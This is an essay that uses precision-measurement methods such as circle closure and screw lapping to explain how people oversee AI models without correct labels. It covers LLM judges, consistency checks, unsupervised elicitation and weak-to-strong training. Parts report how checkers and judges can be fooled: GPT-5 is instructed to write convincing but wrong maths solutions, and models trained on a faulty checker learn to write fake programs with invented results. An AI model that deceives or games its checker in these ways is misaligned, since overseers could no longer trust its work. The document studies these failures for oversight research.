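With three bulges and measurements at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, all three arrows point the same way, so μ = 3, the denominator is zero and the pattern cannot be detected. Moving the third position to 230 degrees makes μ² about 8.46. The pattern can then be measured, but its standard uncertainty is about four times what it would be if the arrows cancelled completely.

Cox and Lazzari measured a glass hemisphere at 22 unevenly spaced positions, with 2,000 readings per turn. The hemisphere departed from roundness by 4.5 nanometres and the spindle by 33.1, so they measured an error about one-seventh the size of the instrument's own. Neighbouring readings tended to err in the same direction. Cox and Lazzari allowed for this by resampling whole turns instead of individual readings, which gave a standard uncertainty of 0.9 nanometres for the hemisphere. Treating the readings as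 independent had given at most 0.06.

### Showing a judge two answers in both orders

Developers often use a language model as a judge. It reads two answers to a question and gives a probability that the first is better. The judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and an overseer can reverse the direction of this error by swapping the answers.

Let p(A over B) be the judge's probability for A when A comes first, and p(B over A) its probability for B when B comes first. Without any preference for position, p(A over B) would equal 1 − p(B over A). The overseer averages these two estimates:

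p = [p(A over B) + 1 − p(B over A)] / 2.

Suppose the judge would give A a probability of 0.40 if position had no effect, and that coming first adds 0.15. With A first, A gets 0.55 and wins. With B first, B gets 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 and wins, leaving A with 0.25. A's average is (0.55 + 0.25)/2 = 0.40, so the overseer chooses B. She can also calculate the bias from the two winning probabilities, 0.55 and 0.75. They would add to 1 without the bias, but they add to 1.30, so the bias is half the excess, or 0.15.

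The bias may differ between questions, as long as it is the same in both orders for a given pair. It cannot always be a fixed amount of probability, since adding 0.15 to 0.95 gives more than 1. Suppose that coming first triples an answer's odds, and that the judge would otherwise give A a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. The two estimates for A are then about 0.92 and 0.57, which average 0.75. The overseer still picks the right answer but understates the judge's confidence. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would recover 0.80 exactly.

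Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a preference for longer ones. If A in the first example is longer, and this adds 0.20 to its probability in either order, then A gets 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.75 when it comes first. When B comes first, B gets 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, leaving A with 0.45. A's average is (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60, so the overseer now chooses A. Averaging cancels the preference for first place but leaves the full preference for length, because an answer's length, like its quality, is the same in either order.

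To separate length from quality, the overseer would need to change one without changing the other. She could pad B with harmless sentences until it is as long as A. But padding may make B worse, and deciding whether it has would require the same kind of judgement she was trying to check.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, and three colleagues applied a similar idea to a model's internal activity. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. The method searches without labels for a direction in a model's internal states that separates true statements from false ones.

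The researchers write each question in two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and record the model's internal state for each. They shift the two groups to a common average so that the word "yes" or "no" alone doesn't give the answer away. Then they train a probe, a small formula that turns an internal state into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

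The first term is small when the two values add to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The probe could do this by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one value of each pair towards 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

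Other properties besides truth also fit these requirements. The values fit equally well if they are all reversed, so the researchers still have to find out which end of the direction means "true". More seriously, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were positive.

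A probe can pass the consistency check while tracking an irrelevant word. Suppose it gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every review containing "banana", and does the opposite for every review containing "shed". The two values always add to 1, so the answers are never contradictory, and the values show no uncertainty.

### Swap-consistency as a training signal

The AI agents whose weak-to-strong results Anthropic published in April 2026 combined contrast-consistent search with order-swapping in one of their most successful methods, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The strong model's task is to judge which of two chat answers is better, and the method has three main steps:

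1. It trains a probe on the strong model's internal states, using each pair of answers in both orders. It fixes the direction of the probe by choosing the one that agrees with the weak labels on most pairs.
2. It trains the strong model briefly on the weak labels, again in both orders. Pairs on which the probe and the weak label disagree count for very little.
3. It makes small random changes to the model, scores each change on 200 pairs without using their labels, and moves the model towards the changes that score better.

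The score in the third step is the average over the pairs of

[1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|] × |2*p* − 1|.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the first-placed answer in the original and swapped orders, and *p* is its probability on the pair it is judging. The first factor is 1 when the model's judgments in the two orders agree perfectly. The second is 0 when the model is undecided and 1 when it is certain, so the model can't score well by giving 0.5 to everything.

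The formula rewards some bad judges as highly as good ones. Suppose A is the better answer and B is the longer one:

| What the judge picks | p₁ (A first) | p₂ (B first) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| The longer answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Neither (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The score heavily penalises a preference for the answer shown first, but it does not distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length. Even a judge that always picked the worse answer would score 0.90. The weak labels therefore have to steer the model towards quality, through the choice of direction in the first step and the training in the second. If the weak teacher also prefers longer answers, its labels may lead the model to prefer them too, and the third step would not correct this.

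Swapping also can't supply a preference that the model lacks. Another of the agents' methods estimates the correct labels partly from the strong model's untrained preferences, read in both orders. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a production model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to preferences too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that questioning the model better would have drawn out stronger ones.

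## Using a known total to fix the remaining unknowns

The angles around a point add up to exactly 360 degrees. Metrologists use the term "closure" for a known constraint on a complete set of quantities. This closure lets them calibrate a divided circle without a standard angle.

### Closing the circle

An indexing table is a rotary table that locks at evenly spaced positions. Suppose a machinist has one with four positions and wants to know how far each segment between neighbouring positions is from the intended 90 degrees. *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure* (Estler, 1998) describes a method that uses a block with two mirrored faces and an autocollimator, an instrument that shines light at a mirror and measures small changes in the mirror's angle. The two faces should also be 90 degrees apart, but the machinist doesn't need to know their true angle.

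1. The machinist sets the block on the table with one face towards the autocollimator and takes a reading.
2. She turns the table through one segment, which brings the other face round, and takes a second reading. The change between the readings is the segment's error minus the block's.
3. She leaves the table where it is, turns the block back so that its first face meets the light again, and repeats the process for the next segment.

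Let a₁ to a₄ be the errors of the segments and *x* the error of the block. The four differences are

m₁ = a₁ − *x*,  m₂ = a₂ − *x*,  m₃ = a₃ − *x*,  m₄ = a₄ − *x*.

This leaves four equations for five unknowns. But the segments make up a full circle, so their errors must cancel:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 0.

Adding the four differences therefore leaves only −4*x*, which gives

*x* = −(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) / 4,

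and adding *x* to each difference gives that segment's error. Suppose the differences are −2, −6, −9 and −3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). They total −20, so the block's error is +5, and the segments' errors are +3, −1, −4 and +2.

Without the 360-degree total, all five errors could shift by the same amount without changing the readings. Segment errors of +13, +9, +6 and +12 arcseconds with a block error of +15 arcseconds give the same differences. The total rules out these errors because the segments would add up to 360 degrees and 40 arcseconds.

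If each difference has a standard uncertainty of u₀ and there are *n* segments, the uncertainty is

u₀/√*n* for the block  and  u₀√((*n* − 1)/*n*) for each segment.

With four segments, the uncertainty is 0.50u₀ for the block's error and 0.87u₀ for each segment. The block's error is better known because the block takes part in every comparison. Each segment is also known slightly better than it would be from a single measurement, because the readings on the other segments help to determine it. With 12 segments, the uncertainty for each segment rises to 0.96u₀, and this benefit has almost gone. Estler points out that closure supplies only one piece of information, and more unknowns dilute it.

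Closure also can't supply the unit of measurement. If the autocollimator reads 1% high, every calculated error is 1% too large, and the segments' errors still add up to zero. The machinist therefore needs a calibrated autocollimator, although 1% of a few arcseconds is very little. A steady drift that adds the same amount to every difference doesn't change the segments' calculated errors, because the calculation assigns all of it to the block.

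A single misreading does more damage. If she writes down +2 instead of −2 for the first difference, she will get +4 for the block and +6, −2, −5 and +1 for the segments. The segment values still add up to zero, so she cannot catch the mistake without an extra comparison, as with the three plates.

Machinists can get more information than they need to solve for the unknowns by stacking two indexing tables and comparing every segment of one with every segment of the other. With three positions on each table, there are nine comparisons and two known totals for six unknowns. The machinist can predict some readings from others, so a misreading will conflict with its predicted value. With 12 positions on each table, the 144 comparisons also reduce each segment's uncertainty to about 0.28u₀.

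### Answers that have to add up

Some sets of answers from an AI model must also add up to a known total. Suppose an overseer asks for the probabilities of four outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and the model gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. These add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so at least one is too high. On the circle, the total was enough to find the unknown because it entered every comparison equally. But a model might inflate all its answers equally or only one of them, so the total alone doesn't show which answers are too high.

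Some models do consistently inflate their answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly, and found that it tends to give too much probability to statements that name a single option. When three options covered every possibility, its probabilities added up to 1.14 instead of 1.

But suppose the right probabilities in the first example are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, so that only the first answer was wrong. The overseer doesn't know this and subtracts 0.025 from each answer. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.0100 to 0.0075. It would fall by 0.0025 whatever the right probabilities were, as long as they add up to 1. She has made the set of answers more accurate without any labels. But three answers that were right are now wrong, most of the original error remains, and she can't tell from the corrected total how much.

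Comparisons between answers are constrained by transitivity. A judge who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If she prefers C to A, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, though not necessarily the last. This is a weak test. Six of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three answers are consistent, so a judge who tossed a coin for each verdict would pass three times in four, and one who always chose the longer answer would always pass.

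### Contradictions in chess and forecasting

An overseer can spot contradictions in answers that she could not have produced herself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. A beginner can't tell whether Leela has rated a position correctly. But if the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, she knows that rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change who is winning.

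Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Across 200,000 positions of this kind, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance. Letting Leela search eight times as far reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did.

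Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models, since superseded, to forecast future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Bayes' rule links the probabilities of two events:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1. They also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2.

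| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it was aimed at but did not help with the others. The increases in the last two rows are about five cases each, so they may be chance. Several studies reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found that training can also make models more coherent. An overseer who sees a model pass one check should still not assume that it would pass a different one.

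Later work found that consistency and accuracy tend to go together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scored contradictions by how much someone could improve the forecasts whatever happened, like the 0.0025 in the earlier example. Forecasters that did better on some of these checks also tended to be more accurate. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, under which an event's overall probability must equal the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong. In both studies, researchers needed the true answers to establish the connection.

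### Estimating error rates from logical exclusion

Counting contradictions doesn't give an error rate, because a contradiction doesn't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by combining logical rules with the agreement between several classifiers. Its main data came from NELL, a project that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "bird". Six classifiers judged about 554,000 phrases. Some rules were exclusions (nothing is both a city and a bird), and others put one category inside another (every bird is an animal).

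If the more reliable classifiers label a phrase a city and another labels it a bird, the exclusion rule counts against the one that chose bird. Since the classifiers' reliability isn't known in advance, the method estimates their error rates and the right categories together, adjusting both until they fit the rules as well as possible. On seven mutually exclusive categories, the estimated error rates for each category were off by a total of about 15 percentage points, or roughly 2.5 per classifier, compared with a total of 23 for the best rival method.

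The rules also helped resolve an ambiguity. Classifiers would agree just as often if all their answers were reversed, so agreement alone cannot distinguish a 10% error rate from a 90% one. The mutual exclusion rules help because reversing the answers would place a phrase that belongs to one of the seven categories in the other six at once, which the rules forbid. Where the rules do not settle the matter, Platanios and colleagues assume that most classifiers do better than chance.

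The method can still miss a mistake that is consistent with the rules. If all six classifiers put "whale" under fish and not under mammal, they agree and break no exclusion, so the method would count six correct answers.

### Internal coherence maximization

Simple rules such as exclusion say little about most questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much richer constraint, which comes from a language model's own expectations about which labels belong together. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had no further training from human feedback. The method scores a set of labels by

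U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. The researchers hide one label, show the model the remaining labelled examples and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They do this for every example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. If four labels each get a probability of 0.9, P is −0.42, and if each gets 0.5, P is −2.77. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, labelling every claim "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

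There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical link to those it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair that scores best.
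4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it accepts the change only with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and the search goes on. Accepting some bad changes early helps it escape from poor starting points.

The method may pick the same example again later, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

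The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models trained on other labels and with that of contrast-consistent search, which uses a much simpler consistency requirement.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Other labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
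| Which chat answer is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rater per pair) | 53.0% |

In another task, which is closer to the situation of a weak overseer, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Human judges were right 60% of the time. The model reached 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones, so people could not have taught it this well by labelling the examples themselves.

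Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from a separate production model that Anthropic already used to rate answers, so this comparison also relied on a reference.

The method fails when nothing points the model to the desired concept. In one test, the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one. The model's only instruction was to choose the better poem, and it did no better than chance. According to Anthropic, the method also fails with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. A follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the method fell behind training on correct labels when the training set grew from about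 2,000 examples to 30,000. This is probably because larger training runs teach the model new things, which it can learn from correct labels but not from its own.

### Supervision from pretraining

If nobody labels the examples, something else must be steering the labels towards the truth. In January 2026 a theoretical account, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, traced it to pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

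log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + ...

Internal coherence maximization uses a close variant, in which the model predicts each label from all the others, not only those before it. The negative of coherence is also the length in bits of the shortest description of the answers, in a code based on the model's predictions. Searching for coherent answers therefore draws on whatever the model learned from its training text, and in this sense the people who wrote that text supervise the method.

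Qiu and colleagues consider methods that learn from some labelled examples while favouring answers with short descriptions. They prove that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the expectations that determine description length are as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. A pretrained model is the closest approximation available. The guarantee covers the worst cases, and they acknowledge that other methods may do better on typical problems. They conjecture, but do not prove, that coherence is enough without labelled examples in the objective.

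Even with perfect expectations, the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a model guesses which sauces someone uses. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer. But when the other combinations are included, mustard on burgers has a probability of 0.35 in total, and so does ketchup on fries. Guessing mustard and ketchup would therefore give an average of 0.70 correct answers out of two, compared with 0.60 for mayonnaise on both.

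Comparing answers can still help a weak judge. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to hard maths problems. When asked to judge the solutions directly, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored the deceptive ones higher. The researchers then used the same model to measure how much more probable each group of solutions to related problems became when taken together, and the honest solutions scored higher. However, GPT-5 was following an instruction to deceive and had not learned to defeat this measure.

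Qiu and colleagues also consider whether the search could settle on a coherent set of falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that most such sets conflict with the training text and so score badly, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Scoring against the training text offers little protection against a falsehood that the text repeats consistently.

Other methods may also pick up a property that is more prominent to the model than truth, as the probes did when they sorted film reviews by "banana" and "shed". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute, on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning.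 The task was to identify the true statements, but nearly all the methods sorted them more by leaning than by accuracy. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths solutions. The researchers warn that an overseer without correct labels might not notice such failures until they caused serious harm.

### What a check without labels cannot measure

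Contradictions among a model's answers set a minimum on the number of errors, but certification requires a maximum. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of statements, and the two statements in each pair can't both be true. If it says yes to both statements in every pair, at least 100 of its 200 answers are wrong. If it says yes to exactly one in every pair, its answers are consistent, but anywhere from 0 to 200 of them could be wrong.

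Circle closure avoids this problem because each reading physically depends on the angles. A segment that is 3 arcseconds too large changes the reading by 3 arcseconds.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar limit for calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 80% of answers right when it is 80% confident. Its calibration error is the average gap between the two. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer. Its calibration error is 0 if 80% of its answers are right, and 0.5 if only 30% are. The model's answers, its confidence and any other signals from it are the same in both cases, so a method that uses no correct labels must give the same estimate. That estimate will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases, however many questions the overseer asks.

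Wang says the worst-case error is at least 0.5 if the gap can vary enough with confidence. This figure is too high for most models because it requires a calibration error of 1, which is possible only if every answer is either wrong with complete confidence or right with zero confidence. For a model that is always 80% confident, the largest possible gap is 0.8, so the bound is 0.4. The argument still holds with the lower figure.

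The theorem assumes that the overseer can't rule out either case, but sometimes she can. If the model answers that 7 × 8 is 54, she can do the multiplication herself and use the result as a label. Wang notes that access to a model's internals can also help if it narrows the relationship between confidence and accuracy to a small family of curves. Internal coherence maximization instead assumes that the labels a pretrained model scores as coherent are usually true. This assumption held on the benchmarks but not for the poems or the political statements, and checking it required correct labels.

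Confidence is still useful for deciding what to check. On a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, Wang found that three models were right more often when they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. An overseer with limited time could start with the least confident answers.

She needs correct labels to find out how far to trust the confidence, and she needs more of them for better models. If a model is wrong on 1% of questions, she needs on the order of 100 labelled questions to detect a calibration error of about the same size. At 0.1%, she needs about 1,000. Like the autocollimator's calibration, these labels have to come from outside the procedure.

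## Averaging weak labels, and when a student exceeds its teacher

A workshop can also improve a part without identifying its errors, by letting many small errors cancel. Henry Maudslay did this with screws in the early nineteenth century. In a screw-cutting lathe, a guide-screw moves the tool along the work, so any unevenness in the guide's thread ends up in the new screw. Holtzapffel describes in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* how Maudslay ran two guide-screws together, joined their nuts with a bar and moved the tool from the middle of the bar. If one guide was 3 thousandths of an inch ahead at some point and the other 1 thousandth behind, the tool was only 1 thousandth ahead.

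By this and other means, Maudslay made a brass screw about seven feet long with very even threads. Comparison with a standard measure showed that its total length was still wrong by almost a sixteenth of an inch. Averaging can't remove an error that the guides share. If both are one part in a thousand too coarse, their average is too. Maudslay corrected the length separately, with a lever that shifted the tool slightly as it travelled. The lever's long arm followed a slanted straight bar, and its short arm, a tenth as long, moved the tool. A slant of five-eighths of an inch over the whole cut would correct an error of a sixteenth.

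### A long nut on a screw

The American physicist Henry Rowland needed better screws than this for ruling diffraction gratings, which are plates with thousands of parallel lines to the inch that split light into its colours. His article *Screw*, in the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica, explains how to make one. The machinist cuts a screw with 20 threads to the inch and clamps an 11-inch nut around it, with emery and oil between them. For two weeks she runs the nut back and forth, tightening it as the metal wears and turning it end for end every ten minutes. Water around the screw keeps its temperature constant to within 1 °C.

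The nut spans about 220 threads, so a thread that is out of line with the others rubs harder and wears down. *Understanding and modeling errors in machines* (Slocum, 2000) gives the general rule that averaging over many similar features divides random error by the square root of their number, which is about 15 for 220 independent errors. Averaging does not reduce errors that the features share. A ball bearing averages out the roughness of its tracks because many balls share the load, but it still follows any error in the tracks' overall shape. Likewise, if every thread on Rowland's screw were 0.1% too far from the next, a nut with the same spacing would fit perfectly everywhere, and over 9 inches the screw would carry it 0.009 inches too far.

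Grinding also can't correct faults that come from mounting the finished screw in a machine. In Rowland's own ruling machine, the dial that turned the screw was slightly off-centre, which displaced the lines by up to 1/300,000 of an inch once per turn, enough to ruin every grating. To measure such an error, he ruled a short grating, cut it in two and laid one half over the other, shifted by half a turn of the screw. This put any error in the two halves out of step, so the dark bands that appeared were wavy if there was an error and straight if there was none. He then cancelled the error with a guide that nudged the nut back and forth once per turn.

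### Mapping the errors of a measuring machine

Maudslay's slanted bar and Rowland's moving guide are early examples of error mapping, which means measuring a repeatable error and applying the opposite correction. Computers made this practical for whole machines. In the 1970s, engineers at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) tried it on the M5Z, a measuring machine built by the Moore company. *Three Dimensional Metrology* recounts that they considered a cheaper machine, which would have had more room to improve, but most cheap machines had large random errors that mapping could not correct. The M5Z returned to the same horizontal position to within about 25 nanometres.

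A slide that should move in a straight line can go wrong in six ways. It can travel the wrong distance, drift sideways or vertically, or rotate about any of three axes. The engineers measured these errors at points 5 cm apart throughout the machine's working space, using laser interferometers, straight-edges and electronic levels. A computer stored the results and subtracted the error at each position.

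If a machine goes 400 nanometres too far at a certain point, give or take 25, the computer can subtract the 400, leaving the random 25 and any error in the map. Accuracy can therefore approach repeatability, but only if the engineers have references good enough to make the map. The map is also valid only under the conditions in which they made it. The M5Z's motors gave off heat, so the engineers ran water at 20 °C around them. Slocum warns that mapping may not work well for errors caused by heat, because the conditions keep changing.

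### Random and systematic mistakes in labels

Both ideas help explain how a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels and become more accurate than its teacher. Suppose a weak teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 20% of them wrong. Suppose also that its mistakes are random, so nothing in a review predicts whether its label is wrong. Among 100 similar negative reviews, about 80 have the label "negative" and 20 "positive". The student's best guess for every such review is "negative", which is right every time. Even with only nine similar reviews, the majority label is right 98% of the time.

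Suppose instead that the teacher mislabels the longest 20% of reviews and gets all the others right. The student can predict these labels perfectly by learning to judge a review by its content and reverse the answer if the review is long. More examples only make this rule easier to learn. The table adds a third teacher, which mislabels the longest 10% of reviews and an equal number chosen at random from the rest. The table's figures are for a student that could reach 100% accuracy with correct labels, has plenty of examples, and learns whatever patterns the labels contain without memorising individual labels.

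| Teacher's mistakes | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's agreement with teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 80% | 100% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% random, 10% systematic | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 20% systematic | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0 |

An overseer who has only the teacher's labels sees only the agreement column, which ranks the students in the wrong order. The student that copied every mistake appears flawless, and the perfect student appears to be wrong on a fifth of the reviews.

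Burns and colleagues tested this contrast in a simplified setting, training small formulas on a model's internal representation of science questions. In one test, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. The researchers then trained the student on correct labels instead, flipping enough at random to match the teacher's accuracy, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also randomly flipped some labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student's accuracy roughly matched what this teacher's had been before the flips, so training had averaged away the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

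### The 2023 experiment

Real weak models make mistakes of both kinds. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on the labels of much smaller ones. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. The PGR was only about 0.1 for predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

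The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The researchers had more success when they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The added term helps if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher. On some datasets it made no difference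 or made results worse.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues doubt this will hold when the teachers are people. Their students had probably learned little about how small models go wrong, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human errors. They also worried that their students had an unfair advantage, because the training text already included examples of people doing these tasks well. An experiment with images partly addresses this concern. AlexNet, an old image classifier, taught a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42.

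### When the checker's errors can grow

In the film-review example, the share of wrong labels stays at 20% throughout training. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, because the model produces its own answers and a checker decides which to reward. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a checker's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as a keyword. If the checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, both at random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

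J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With 20% of each, J is 0.6. The model learns more slowly, but still in the right direction.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error while training two models to add and subtract decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Always rejecting right answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting certain kinds of wrong answers did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer close to the right one, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the models stopped improving. Another accepted anything containing the word "python". The models learned to write what looked like a program followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The same rule with the word "Certainly" only stopped them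 from improving further. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur, so an overseer can't judge a checker by its average accuracy alone.

### What theory predicts

Mathematical work since 2023 has tried to pin down when a student exceeds its teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the gain to mistakes that the student cannot fit without making additional errors elsewhere. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a student that learns the closest match to the teacher's labels that its features allow. Split the teacher's average squared error into a part *R* that the student can represent and a part *N* that it cannot, and let *A* be the error that the student would have even with correct labels. Then

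teacher's error = *R* + *N*  and  student's error = *R* + *A*,

so the student gains *N* − *A*. Take a teacher with an error of 10 and a student with *A* = 2. If the student can represent only 3 of the 10, its error is 5. If it can represent 9, its error is 11, and it would have been better to use the teacher directly. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore be worth very different amounts to the same student, and one teacher can suit one student and not another.

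Several mechanisms can stop a student from reproducing its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the earlier explanations into greater capacity, stronger or different regularization, and stopping training early. Regularization penalizes complicated solutions, which makes it harder to fit accidental patterns in the labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can compensate for a teacher that was regularized too little. They also show that a student can learn a task's easy features from the teacher while drawing on its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture.

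Stopping early matters because a student can learn the true pattern before it learns the teacher's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that a small image-processing student network with plentiful data corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but that further training could make it worse.

The gain can be large under favourable conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study networks in which only the last layer learns. They found cases where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears. These networks are much simpler than language models. The results explain why a gain is possible,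 but an overseer can't use them to calculate how large it will be for a particular pair of models.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The strongest experimental results come from the AI agents in Anthropic's April 2026 study. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was comparing chat answers. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods for this task, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

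Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a vague starting direction and access to a forum for sharing findings. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained the models and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Within five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached almost triple the human score.

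The researchers then applied two of the best methods to new tasks, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat answers | Checking maths solutions | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | Not stated | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

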